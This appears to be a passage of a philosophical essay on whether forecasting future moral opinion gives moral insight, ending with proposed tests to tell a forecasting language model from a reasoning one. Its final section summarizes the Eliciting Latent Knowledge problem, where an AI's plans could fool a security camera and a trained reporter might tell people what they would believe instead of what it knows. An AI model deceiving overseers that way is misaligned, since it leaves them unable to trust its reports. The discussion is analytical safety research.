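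A follower of Marx can answer that Marx condemned capitalism for its cruelty as well as predicting its end. Popper agreed that moral outrage was Marx's real motive. On that reading, workers could learn from the prediction that their cause was achievable, which is a good use of a forecast, but the justice of the cause didn't depend on the prediction.

Popper's argument doesn't rule out treating future opinion as evidence, either. A doctor who expects her colleagues to give up a treatment has some reason to doubt it now, because medicine tends to correct its mistakes. She doesn't think their giving it up will make it ineffective. Moral futurism makes the stronger claim that a view is right because it will prevail. If the Confederacy had won and the world had come to agree with Stephens, as he predicted, a consistent futurist would have had to accept that he was right.

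### When would future opinion settle the question?

How much a forecast can settle depends on what makes a moral claim true. Suppose we knew what people in 2100 will think about eating meat.

| View | What would make "eating meat is wrong" true | What we could conclude from opinion in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Relativism | The standards of a particular society | What will be wrong for people in 2100 |
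| Constructivism | The outcome of a suitable procedure of reasoning | Little, unless people in 2100 have followed that procedure |
| Ideal convergence | What all inquirers would eventually agree on under good conditions | Perhaps the direction in which inquiry is heading |
| Realism | Facts that hold whatever anyone thinks | Something, if people in 2100 are good judges |

Opinion forecasts matter most to ethics if relativism is true. If each society's standards fix what is right for its own members, we can learn what will be right for our descendants by correctly forecasting their standards. But that gives us no reason to live by those standards now, any more than a relativist in London must live by the standards of Riyadh. To give us such a reason, the relativist would have to add that later standards outrank earlier ones, which is moral futurism again.

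People who believe in ideal convergence can more plausibly claim to learn moral truth from a forecast. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described scientific truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates will eventually agree on. If moral truth is like that, a forecast of the final agreement would be a discovery of the truth. But opinion in 2100 can't be treated as the final agreement, since investigators may still have a long way to go by then, or may have stopped investigating. They may also never agree, in which case there would be no truth of this kind to forecast.

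For both constructivists and believers in convergence, the opinion that matters is one that people would form under better conditions, which can be very different from what they will actually think. In the village where a rumour about poisoned wells is spreading, an accurate forecast is that most people will soon favour expelling the minority. If everyone knew that the wells were clean, most might not favour it. Nobody can check this second claim by waiting, because it is about a situation that may never arise.

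Some institutions try to create better conditions and see what people then conclude. In 2016 the Irish government set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members of the public, chaired by a judge. The members spent several weekends hearing experts and campaigners on abortion. In April 2017, 64% of those voting recommended legalizing it without restriction as to reasons. In a referendum a year later, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The questions were different, but the assembly was a fair guide to what the public would accept. An opponent of abortion could accept all of this and still think both the assembly and the voters were wrong.

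### Proposals to extrapolate values

The best-known proposal for using idealized opinion in artificial intelligence (AI) is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. In 2004, he proposed that the makers of an extremely powerful AI should have it work out what humanity would want if people knew more, could think faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. Under his proposal, the AI should act where the resulting wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

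A system that acted on the opinions people would hold if they understood more would spare programmers from writing their own moral opinions into it. Such a system built in 1750 might have predicted that people would oppose slavery once they understood it better, whereas one that copied their actual opinions would have protected slavery. But an accurate forecast of opinion in 1760 would have predicted support for slavery in much of the world, so skill at ordinary forecasting would not have been enough to lead the system to oppose it.

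The philosopher John Danaher has a more modest use for thinking about future values. In a 2021 article he calls for "axiological futurism", the systematic study of how values might change. He wants it to widen people's sense of what later societies could care about, so that they don't plan for the distant future as if present values were permanent. For example, a city designing a cemetery to last 300 years might want to know which attitudes to the dead are likely to survive. Even with a complete list of possible values, someone would still have to judge which ones deserve respect and which are realistic enough to plan for.

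The February 2026 preprint that tested GPT-4o's forecast of acceptance of same-sex relations makes a proposal closer to survey research. It suggests aligning AI partly with forecasts of what people would value if they had material abundance, good information and time to deliberate, and were free from political manipulation. It recommends forecasting a range of values for each set of conditions instead of a single figure for a given year.

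The author uses the 24-point gap between the richest and poorest quarters of GSS respondents in acceptance of same-sex relations to estimate how far opinion could move if scarcity ended. He accepts that the gap may have other causes. Being rich in an unequal society is also different from living in a society where everyone is rich. Richer Americans also tend to be less keen on the government reducing income differences. If we read that gap in the same way, people in a world of abundance would care less about inequality. Many people would say that the rich oppose redistribution because they would have to pay for it, and that their view is therefore a bad guide. Anyone who accepts the first gap as a guide but rejects the second is relying on a judgement that did not come from the survey.

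The preprint also treats the 48-year rise in acceptance as the pattern to follow and the recent fall as probable noise. There are statistical reasons for this, but opinion can move in the wrong direction for decades. If acceptance had fallen for 48 years and then risen for three, people who see nothing wrong with same-sex relations would probably hope that the recent rise was the real signal.

Its author describes forecasts as one contribution to democratic debate, alongside present preferences and philosophical argument, and does not claim that they have moral authority. He says that nobody should use them to override what people now want without a democratic mandate. He also concedes that the choice of conditions is political. This position avoids moral futurism, but it leaves the hard choice to the participants in that debate.

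### Does choosing the conditions take a moral verdict?

Almost any description of better conditions contains a choice that people with different moral views would make differently. For example, people may be required to be well informed, but nobody can attend to every fact, so someone has to decide whether a group discussing meat will watch film from a slaughterhouse or visit a family that would lose its farm. The ban on manipulation is also hard to apply, because a sermon that a believer finds moving may look like manipulation to an atheist.

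The choice of participants alone can decide the outcome. Suppose 30 slaveholders and 70 enslaved people live on an island, and everyone would vote in their own interest even after long discussion. If only the slaveholders deliberate, they will vote unanimously for slavery, but if everyone does, slavery will lose 70 to 30. Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Yudkowsky's proposal raises the same question on a larger scale, because its makers would have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Including every living human would still leave out animals and people not yet born. Letting people improve according to their own ideals doesn't solve the problem, since a fanatic may want above all to become more fanatical.

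Russ Shafer-Landau, a moral realist, turned this into a dilemma for constructivists in 2003. If they build moral requirements into the procedure, such as equal respect for everyone affected, then some moral truths don't come from the procedure. If they leave all moral requirements out, they can't guarantee that its results won't be monstrous. Constructivists can reply that some requirements are part of reasoning itself, such as being consistent and knowing the relevant facts. But we can at least imagine a consistent, well-informed slaveholder, so those requirements may not be enough.

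However, a person can often choose sensible conditions without first deciding the question at issue. Courts exclude the defendant's relatives from the jury without knowing whether he is guilty. Similarly, someone with no settled view of slavery can see that a discussion of it is missing important evidence if no enslaved person takes part. She has made a judgement about who knows what, and perhaps a modest moral judgement about who deserves a hearing, but she has not assumed that slavery is wrong.

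The choice of conditions becomes suspicious when people make it after seeing the results. An opponent of meat who adds slaughterhouse films to the programme because the first group voted in favour of eating meat is using the procedure to express her own verdict. One safeguard is to have people on both sides agree on the conditions before anyone deliberates or runs a forecast. This won't work if one side rejects the idea of a fair hearing, as many slaveholders would have done. Anyone who goes ahead without that side's consent has to defend the fairness of the hearing on moral grounds, because a forecast made under the disputed conditions can't show that those conditions are fair.

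## What moral insight requires beyond a correct forecast

Moral insight requires a person to reach her verdict because of the reasons that support it, so a correct forecast isn't enough. There are also several ways to hold the right view with little or no insight.

### Getting the verdict right, and not by luck

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi. Huck responds to Jim's kindness and his longing for his family, which are good reasons to help him, but he believes he is doing wrong and expects to go to hell for it. Although he does the right thing, he hasn't discovered that slavery is wrong.

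Moral insight therefore requires a correct verdict, or at least one that is better justified than its rivals. John Locke's case for toleration partly met this standard, but he excluded atheists for a poor reason. He thought that promises and oaths could not bind someone who didn't believe in God.

The verdict must also be more than a lucky guess. Suppose an inn has ten pamphlets about bear-baiting, nine defending it and one attacking it. A farmer who believes whatever he reads picks one up at random. If he picks the one attacking bear-baiting, he will correctly conclude that it is wrong, but he had a 90% chance of concluding the opposite.

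Philosophers such as Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard exclude this kind of luck with a safety condition, under which a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. But if tormenting bears for fun is wrong in every possible situation, the farmer's belief could never have been false, so it meets the condition however he formed it. A pupil's guess that 7 × 8 is 56 meets it for the same reason. Philosophers usually fix this by asking whether the same method could easily have produced a false belief about this question or a similar one, and the farmer's method could have.

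### Taking someone's word for it

Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking further, she asks a friend she knows is reliable. The friend says it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. If the friend is right, Eleanor's belief is correct, and not by luck, but she couldn't explain why eating meat is wrong.

Eleanor comes from the work of the philosopher Alison Hills. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim that someone passes on without reasons. She argues that people can gain knowledge from it but not usually moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong believes the right explanation of why it is wrong, and can normally

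- follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words;
- draw the conclusion from the reasons, and supply the reasons when she hears only the conclusion;
- do the same for cases that are similar but not identical.

Hills thinks understanding matters for action too. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, perhaps with good intentions. But he isn't responding to what makes it right, so on her view his action lacks moral worth.

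Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, sees no more wrong with taking moral advice than with taking medical advice. In one of her examples, a couple asks a friend whether it would be fair to expect the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. It is sensible to trust the friend because, unlike the couple, she has no money at stake. Sliwa also compares recognizing unfairness to reading X-rays, a skill that some people have practised more than others. She thinks cases like Eleanor's seem troubling for other reasons. If a man has to phone a friend to find out whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit, it is worrying that he didn't already know.

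Much of this is compatible with Hills's view, since she agrees that some people would do better to follow advice than to work things out badly for themselves. And even if Eleanor is right to trust her friend, the friend, not Eleanor, has the insight.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills's emphasis on explanations and inferences neglects first-hand experience. For example, a child who has been bullied may recognize bullying at a glance where teachers see only teasing, yet be unable to explain the difference. If Sliwa is right, a person with moral insight has to respond to the reasons an act is right or wrong but needn't be able to state them.

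Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. This sensitivity condition suggests a way to tell whether a verdict responds to the reasons. Slavery could hardly have stayed exactly as it was without being wrong, but we can suppose that the facts that make a practice wrong had been different and ask whether the person would still condemn it. Someone who condemns boiling lobsters alive because it hurts them should drop that objection if lobsters turn out to feel nothing. Eleanor's verdict does not respond to the reasons in this way, because she would go on condemning meat until her friend told her to stop, whatever the facts about animals.

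### If the trend had run the other way

People sometimes find an argument convincing mainly because it is gaining support. Suppose an American came to accept same-sex relations in 2012. He explains that they harm nobody and that both partners consent, and he applies the same reasoning to other cases. But he began to find this reasoning convincing when his friends did. If they had been moving towards disapproval, he would have found arguments from tradition just as convincing. He might do well on Hills's list of abilities even though he is following his friends.

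If a person's moral verdict rests on insight, they should still hold it if public opinion were moving the other way. This test is fair only if the person's evidence and the available arguments stay the same. Most people who condemn slavery today would probably have accepted it if they had grown up in a slaveholding family in 1700. But they would also have known different things and heard different arguments, so this doesn't show that they lack insight today.

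| | The facts that make the practice wrong change, but the trend doesn't | The trend reverses, but the facts and arguments don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone with insight** | Changes her verdict | Keeps her verdict |
| **Someone who copies the predicted majority** | Keeps her verdict | Changes her verdict |

A person with moral insight may still become less confident when opinion moves away from her view, because disagreement can be a sign that she is wrong.

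### New cases

Hills discusses Peter, an example from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter correctly believes that sexism is wrong, and he sincerely opposes it. He can recognize blatant instances, but he is bad at seeing subtler ones, and sometimes can't see them even after women have explained their reasons.

British opponents of slavery faced a test of this ability soon after abolition, when sugar planters began to recruit workers from India on contracts lasting several years. In 1840 the colonial secretary, Lord John Russell, refused to support recruitment for British Guiana, partly because it might lead to "a new system of slavery". Unlike slaves, the workers had signed contracts, and the contracts ended. But recruiters often deceived them, and they could go to prison for leaving a plantation without permission. Anyone who understood what was wrong with slavery had to decide which of these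 facts mattered, while someone who had learned only that slavery was wrong could have looked no further than the workers' legal status and seen that they were not slaves.

Hardly anyone extends a moral principle to every case it covers, as Locke's treatment of atheists shows. This makes insight a matter of degree.

### The forecaster who joins the winning side

Suppose a forecaster in 1750 condemns slavery only because she predicts that its opponents will win the argument, and she forms all her moral opinions this way. Her verdict on slavery is correct, but she would have defended it if she had expected the planters to win.

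She is in much the same position as Eleanor, except that she relies on the people of 1900 instead of a friend. If she has good evidence that they will be better judges than her contemporaries, she may gain moral knowledge by deferring to them. But Eleanor can ask her friend what is wrong with eating meat, and perhaps come to understand. The forecaster can't question people who have not been born, so she learns their verdict without their reasons and takes on any mistakes they make.

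### Counting kinds of argument

Moral argument theory scores each side of an issue by counting its appeals to harm, violence, fairness and liberty. Someone could choose his opinions by always taking the side with the higher score. Unlike the forecaster who joins the winning side, he would be responding to a feature of the arguments.

Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853. Opponents said that vaccination injured some children, violated parents' liberty and led to fines that fell hardest on the poor. Supporters appealed mainly to the harm smallpox did. If everyone agreed on this list of arguments, opponents would have three of the four kinds and supporters one, giving opponents an advantage of 3/4 − 1/4, or 0.5.

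But smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the unvaccinated people who caught it, and vaccination seriously injured far fewer. Each side gets one mark for harm in the scores, so the marks cancel out. A person might weigh the deaths against the loss of liberty and still side with the opponents, but the man who counts kinds of argument hasn't done that weighing.

He does meet one condition that the forecaster fails, because he ignores the polls and would keep his opinion if the trend reversed while the arguments stayed the same. He also has an answer for every new case. But he doesn't ask whether an argument is true or how much it matters. If he started to check how often vaccines injure children, and whether a parent's liberty includes exposing other people's children to disease, he would be reasoning morally, and the more he did this, the less he would need the scores.

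### A convert in a growing movement

Early in 1788 a woman in Manchester reads a description of conditions on slave ships and concludes that the slave trade is wrong. She also knows that more than 10,000 people in the town have signed a petition against it, and she expects the movement to grow. Does this knowledge undermine her claim to insight?

It depends on how the petition influenced her. It did no harm if it only led her to read the description, which gave her the reasons, or if it reassured her afterwards. If she thought that many of her neighbours had judged for themselves, their agreement might reasonably raise her confidence from, say, 90% to 95%, but most of her conviction would still come from the ship and the people chained in it. But if she would have dismissed the pamphlet had there been no petition, she was mostly following her neighbours.

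She doesn't need to work everything out alone to have moral insight. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can help one another gain moral understanding, and not only defer to each other. Someone who spent an evening arguing about the pamphlet with her neighbours might well understand the matter better than someone who read it by herself.

But she may not know which description fits her. People often don't know why they believe what they do, and she would prefer to think she had followed the arguments.

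### Appiah's three signs

Appiah's *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (2010) offers a method for guessing which current practices people will one day look back on with dismay. He gives three signs:

- People have already heard the arguments against the practice.
- Its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity, and not to offer moral counterarguments.
- Its supporters avoid facts that might force them to face the evils they take part in, as people who ate slave-grown sugar did.

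His candidates are prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of the elderly and the damage we do to the environment. In the extracts on the Kavvanah blog (2010), he observes that people who eat factory-farmed bacon rarely defend doing so on moral grounds and try not to think about it.

This has some problems as a forecasting method. An argument can be familiar for a long time without succeeding. Appiah himself says in *In Defence of Honour* (The Philosophers' Magazine) that duelling survived condemnation by the law, the church and morality because honour had its own demands. The sign about moral counterarguments doesn't fit the last decades of American slavery well, either. Senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good" in 1837, and Alexander Stephens later defended it as a matter of principle. Anyone relying on that sign would have become less confident of abolition as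 it drew nearer.

The signs can also pick out the wrong practices. Appiah warns that it can be hard to tell movements like abolition from movements like Prohibition while they are happening. By 1910, Americans had heard the case against alcohol for generations, many drinkers defended drinking as a custom, and few of them wanted to think about what drunkenness did to families. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933.

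How well a practice fits the signs can depend on the observer's moral views. Crisis Magazine's *What's headed to history's dustbin* claims that abortion fits them perfectly and complains that Appiah left it out. Supporters of abortion rights would reply that they have a moral argument, based on a woman's control of her body. Someone who finds that argument worthless may count it as an excuse and conclude that abortion lacks a moral defense, which is one of the signs. The sign about avoided facts has a similar problem, because Appiah describes those facts as ones that reveal evils. Avoidance alone doesn't show that a practice is evil, since many people avoid films of heart surgery without suspecting that surgery is wrong.

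An observer with no moral views could use a neutral version of Appiah's method, noting which practices people defend only by appeal to custom and which facts they prefer not to see. That would be forecasting rather than moral reasoning. Green (2010), in a post also called *What will future generations condemn us for?*, points out that unnecessary suffering isn't among Appiah's signs, though he supposes that Appiah takes it for granted.

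But two of the signs also give a person reason to examine her own opinions. If intelligent people have defended a practice for centuries and still have no moral defence to offer, perhaps there isn't one. If I refuse to watch what happens in a slaughterhouse because I suspect it would change my mind, I already have some idea of the reasons to change it. The signs can help a person choose which practices to examine, but to reach a verdict with insight she has to examine the practice itself, as Appiah does when he argues that societies owe more to their isolated old people. He also says we are better off for anticipating the question even when we have no good answer, which makes sense if the purpose is self-criticism rather than forecasting.

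### Is a reliable source enough?

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. The same idea applies easily to moral verdicts. Suppose a hospital can consult a thoughtful ethicist who is right in 80 of every 100 cases, or a machine that is right in 95 for reasons nobody knows. Choosing the ethicist would mean 15 more wrong decisions in every 100 cases, and patients have little reason to accept those errors for the sake of her understanding.

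The 2013 blog post *testimony and moral understanding* makes a related point against Hills. According to the post, understanding is valuable in ways that mere knowledge is not, but relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and there is no reason to think that we would do better to disregard reliable moral testimony.

The best reply is to ask how the hospital knows the machine is right 95% of the time. A weather forecaster's record is easy to check, because everyone can see whether it rained. We can check a moral record only against verdicts we already accept. Suppose there are 100 test questions, majority opinion is right about 90 of them, and the people who write the answer key share the majority's opinions. A machine that copies the majority will score 100, while a person who is right about everything will score 90. The machine scores higher only because the answer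 key marks its 10 wrong answers as correct.

We have better grounds for trusting the machine if we know how it reaches its verdicts. If it responds to suffering, consent and fairness, and no longer judges a practice wrong once the practice stops causing suffering, we have some reason to trust it on questions where our own opinions may be mistaken. A reliabilist can accept this and still value responsiveness to reasons only as evidence of reliability. Hills would disagree, because she thinks a person who acts on someone else's verdicts lacks something even if those verdicts are always correct.

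If the hospital somehow knew that the machine was perfect, it should probably follow the machine. The machine still wouldn't need moral insight, just as a thermometer doesn't need to understand heat. The reliabilist is therefore right that good decisions don't always require insight, but hasn't shown that reliability and insight are the same thing.

### Competence and imitation in language models

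Researchers who study language models draw a very similar distinction. In 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating the moral competence of language models. The roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the roadmap, says in the same article that a system that makes predictions without responding to the relevant reasons is not competent.

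The group also argues that evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform well at scale, for instance before anyone lets it help allocate organs for transplant.

The main obstacle is the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data includes most of the standard dilemmas and people's comments on them, so a good answer to a familiar dilemma is weak evidence of reasoning. The roadmap therefore recommends unfamiliar questions, including an unusual case of artificial insemination that mixes up a family's relationships.

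A model's answers can also fail the safety condition. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". If a new label can reverse a verdict, a model that answered correctly could easily have answered wrongly. Newer models may be steadier, but steadiness isn't enough, since a model could repeat a memorized answer under every label.

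A competent model also has to know which changes to a situation matter. In May's example, deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, and whether you do it on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) found that models generally beat non-experts on standard moral vignettes, but warns that such vignettes may overstate the models' ability. The vignettes already highlight the morally relevant features, so the models don't have to pick them out from many other details.

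Fluent moral language can be misleading too. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models using a scheme that ranks moral reasoning from fear of punishment up to universal principles. Nearly all of the models' explanations used the language of the highest stages, which most people don't use. The paper suggests, without claiming to prove it, that the models picked up the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning in training without the reasoning itself. Some of the models also gave justifications that didn't match their choices, which is stronger evidence of imitation than elevated language, since a good reasoner might use that language too.

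Another approach, proposed in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), is to challenge each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation should break down. This might catch crude imitation, but a model trained on thousands of debates could be good at imitating someone defending an argument, and might do better than the bullied child, who recognizes bullying but can't explain it.

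The MINT Research Lab looks at whether a model notices what matters, connects reasons to features of the case, turns reasons into verdicts, and makes judgements that fit together. It says that it doesn't mainly test whether models reach the right verdict, because reasonable people disagree about verdicts. These abilities are useful to measure, but having them doesn't guarantee moral insight. A clever defender of slavery could make coherent judgements and connect each of them to a reason without having any insight into slavery.

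The roadmap acknowledges another difficulty, that morality varies between cultures, and suggests that each culture may need its own evaluations. But if the evaluators take local opinion as the correct answer, a model could pass every one of these tests by forecasting what local people would say, as the copier does in the hospital example.

May doubts that current systems have moral competence but thinks that future ones might. Training a model to predict text doesn't rule that out. Someone who had to predict a good mathematician's answers to entirely new problems might have to learn mathematics. Similarly, a model that had to predict what careful people would conclude about unfamiliar moral problems might have to learn the reasons that persuade them. But most people's moral opinions, including their prejudices, are easier to predict, and a model that learned to predict only those wouldn't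 need to learn the reasons.

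## Tests that could tell a forecast from an insight

In this section, a pure forecaster is a system that predicts what most people will think and gives that prediction as its own moral verdict, while a reasoner is one that works out its verdict from the reasons for and against a practice. The two may give the same answers to nearly every familiar moral question, so researchers need situations where their answers would differ to tell them apart.

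There are at least five ways to test whether a model's moral verdict is a forecast or an insight. Published experiments come close to two of them: asking for forecasts and verdicts separately, and looking inside the model. The other three are proposals, though they reuse parts of existing research: subtracting simple forecasts from the model's verdicts, choosing questions where forecast and verdict conflict, and reversing the trend in a fictional society.

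### Subtract the baselines

Suppose researchers ask a model how wrong each of 200 practices is, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each practice they also make three forecasts of how many people will condemn it in 30 years. One continues the past trend, one uses the expected growth in income, and one uses argument advantage. They then fit the equation

verdict = *a* + *b*₁ × (trend forecast) + *b*₂ × (wealth forecast) + *b*₃ × (argument forecast) + remainder

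Only the part of the verdict that the forecasts fail to predict could be evidence of insight.

Say the equation gives 55 for keeping prisoners in solitary confinement for years, but the model answers 80, leaving a remainder of 25. The researchers reword the question and ask again. A pure forecaster that relied on these three rules would leave small remainders that changed at random. A reasoner's remainders should persist and fit the reasons it gives. For example, its answers might exceed the forecasts whenever a practice causes severe suffering that the public rarely sees.

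The subtraction can also remove insight, because a good reasoner considers harm, fairness and liberty, which help determine argument advantage. If the reasoner's verdicts correlate with the argument forecast at 0.8, that forecast alone accounts for 64% of the variation in them (0.8 squared), even if the reasoner never considered what other people would believe. A small remainder therefore doesn't show that a model lacks insight.

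A large remainder doesn't prove insight either. Prejudice in the training text or a better forecasting method, such as noticing which causes are gaining young supporters, could also produce a steady remainder.

Strimling and colleagues have already compared how well trends and argument advantage forecast opinion, and researchers could reuse their figures to predict a model's verdicts. They would need another source for practices that predate polling. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, by Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, estimates the moral associations of more than 20,000 concepts in American English over about 150 years. The researchers trained a neural network to infer from old texts how strongly people would have linked a word with moral terms, and whether those terms were positive or negative. The network's estimates correlated at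 about 0.67 with the word associations of people today, so they account for a little under half of the variation.

Something can have negative moral associations without people thinking it is morally wrong. In the reconstruction, for example, diseases have strongly negative moral associations, and the losing side in a war tends to have more negative associations than the winning side. A trend in these scores could therefore reflect pity, fear or defeat as well as condemnation.

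### Ask for the forecast and the verdict separately

Researchers can ask a model what share of people in 2050 will think it wrong to keep orcas in tanks, and then ask in a fresh conversation whether it is wrong. If the model bases its moral judgments only on forecasts of opinion, its two answers will rise and fall together across many such practices. But they will also do so if the model reasons about what is right and society tends to discover moral truths, so a high correlation doesn't show whether the model is forecasting or reasoning.

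A more informative test is to change the forecast and see whether the verdict changes with it. Suppose researchers show the model a new poll in which young people have turned against orca tanks. Its forecast rises from 60% to 75%, and its confidence that the tanks are wrong rises from 70% to 82%. The verdict moves 12 points for a 15-point change in the forecast, a ratio of 0.8.

A pure forecaster would have a ratio of about 1. A reasoner's ratio should usually be much lower, but it needn't be zero, because the opinions of good judges can be evidence.

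Unreliable answers can make a model look more independent than it is. Suppose its forecasts and verdicts correlate at only 0.45. The researchers repeat every question and find that the two rounds of forecasts correlate at 0.9, but the two rounds of verdicts at only 0.5. A standard correction divides the first figure by the square root of the product of the other two:

0.45 / √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67

The underlying link is much stronger than it looked. This matters for models like those Oh and Demberg tested, whose judgements could change when someone relabelled the options.

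*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes fairly close to this test. It gives models situations in which an observer could report what someone had done, and asks whether reporting is morally right, whether people report in such cases, and what the model itself would do. Comparing the answers can show whether a model's choice differs from what it calls right. However, people often fail to do what they think is right, so a prediction of their behaviour is not a forecast of their moral opinions. The questions are also about the present rather than 2050.

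A developer could train a model to give the same verdicts whatever the polls show. Its ratio would then be zero, but it might only be reproducing a list of approved opinions.

### Use divergent cases

Suppose researchers write 40 questions, and the forecast of opinion agrees with the best-supported moral verdict on 36 of them and conflicts with it on the other four, the divergent cases. A pure extrapolator, which continues the trend and gives the result as its verdict, scores 90% with no moral ability. If the researchers balance the set so that forecast and verdict agree on 20 questions and conflict on 20, the same system scores 50%.

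| | 36 agree, 4 conflict | 20 agree, 20 conflict | All 40 conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure extrapolator** | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| **Contrarian, which always rejects the predicted opinion** | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| **Reasoner that is right 80% of the time** | 80% | 80% | 80% |

These figures assume the forecasts are always correct. The extrapolator outscores the reasoner on the unbalanced set. The contrarian scores highest on a set with only divergent cases, although it has no more insight than the extrapolator. Researchers therefore need to include questions where forecast and verdict agree, and report the scores on those separately.

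Even that won't catch every crude rule. A model that opposed any measure restricting a freedom would condemn slavery and many historical persecutions. To catch it, the researchers would have to include cases such as the ban on sending young children down mines, which took a freedom away from parents and employers.

The spread of eugenics is a real case in which predicting moral opinion and judging what was right could lead to different answers. In 1905 Pennsylvania's legislature passed a bill to sterilize people in institutions whom it considered mentally deficient. Governor Samuel Pennypacker vetoed it, partly because he thought it cruel to helpless people whom the state had undertaken to protect. Indiana passed a sterilization law two years later, other states followed, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. A good forecaster in 1927 might well have predicted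 that acceptance would grow, and someone considering whether sterilization was right could have made the same forecast and still agreed with Pennypacker.

Another case is the end of Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War when Black men in the South gained the vote and many held public office. Southern states later took the vote away through poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. When Mississippi adopted a constitution in 1890 to keep Black men from voting, a forecaster had good reason to expect other states to copy it. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

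Whether a case is divergent can depend on the starting date. In 1870, when the Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting, the recent trend was towards equal rights. Someone who extended that trend would have made a poor forecast but reached the right verdict. To avoid rewarding bad forecasting, researchers should sort the questions by what the model predicts, not by what later happened.

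The tests also have to specify whose opinion is being forecast. Most of Mississippi's people were Black in 1890, and few of them can have thought they should lose the vote. A forecast of opinion there conflicts with the moral verdict only if it concerns the white people who held power.

Current models are trained on text that says eugenics ended in disgrace, so they can pass a test about it by repeating that verdict. A model like talkie, whose training text stops in 1930, would be a better subject. But even if it condemned compulsory sterilization, it could be repeating a critic such as G. K. Chesterton, who published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922. Testing models on current moral disputes avoids the problem of memorized verdicts, but researchers then have no agreed answers to score against, and any they write themselves may only reflect their own opinions.

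Clear historical cases are also scarce, so a good result could be luck. With four divergent cases, coin-toss guesses would all be right about 6% of the time. With 20 such cases, 15 or more of the guesses would be right only about 2% of the time.

### Reverse the trend, then change the facts

Researchers can keep a model from relying on history by inventing a society. They might describe an island where every family sends one child, at the age of ten, to work in the salt pans. In one version, the share of islanders who approve of the practice has risen from 30% to 70% over 40 years. In another, it has fallen from 70% to 30%. The model's forecast of future approval should differ between the versions, but its moral verdict on the practice should change little or not at all, because the children's situation is the same in both.

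The researchers then change the children's lives. In the harsh version, they work all day for five years, salt damages their eyes, and they may not leave. In the mild version, they work for an hour after school and can go home whenever they like. Now the verdict should change. These are invented answers to the question of how wrong the tarrow is, from 0 to 100:

| | Pure forecaster | Reasoner | Reciter of present-day morality |
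|---|---|---|---|
| **Harsh work, approval rising** | 20 | 88 | 90 |
| **Harsh work, approval falling** | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| **Mild work, approval rising** | 20 | 28 | 90 |
| **Mild work, approval falling** | 80 | 30 | 90 |

Reversing the trend moves the pure forecaster's verdict by 60 points and the reasoner's by two. When the facts change instead, the forecaster's verdict stays the same, while the reasoner's moves by 60 points.

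The reciter has learned that child labour is wrong and repeats this whenever children work. It passes the first half of the test because its rule doesn't depend on the islanders' polls. It fails the second half here, but a reciter with more rules might know that light work after school is acceptable, and so pass. The researchers should therefore also change morally relevant facts that no familiar rule covers. A contrarian fails as soon as the trend reverses, because it changes sides.

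In this simple form, the second half of the test has a flaw, because a pure forecaster might also condemn the harsh version, expecting the islanders to turn against a custom that injures children. Researchers can prevent this by adding the same later survey result, such as 70% approval in 2060, to every version. If the verdict still changes with the facts, the islanders' future opinion can't be the reason, since it is the same in every version.

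But the model might be predicting the opinions of the people who rate its answers. Those raters probably care about the children's eyes and not about the islanders' polls, so a model that predicted their opinions perfectly would pass both halves of the test.

### Look inside the model

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem with an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each plan it might carry out. Some plans could lose the diamond but leave a reassuring picture, perhaps because they interfere with the camera. The AI has to take this into account to predict the picture, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone. The problem is how its developers could get it to report this.

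They could train the AI to answer questions in simple cases, where people can check what happened, and hope it would also be honest in harder ones. But training could produce either of two systems. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person who saw the video would believe. Their answers are identical in the simple cases, so the training scores can't be used to tell them apart. If the people who supply the correct answers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes.

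The moral version of a human simulator would answer "Is this wrong?" by predicting what people would say, while a direct translator would report the model's own best judgement. Christiano and colleagues designed their example around plain facts, though, which they note are not "philosophically fraught". A model certainly needs to represent what people think about slavery to predict text, but it is much less clear whether it also represents something like the truth about slavery.

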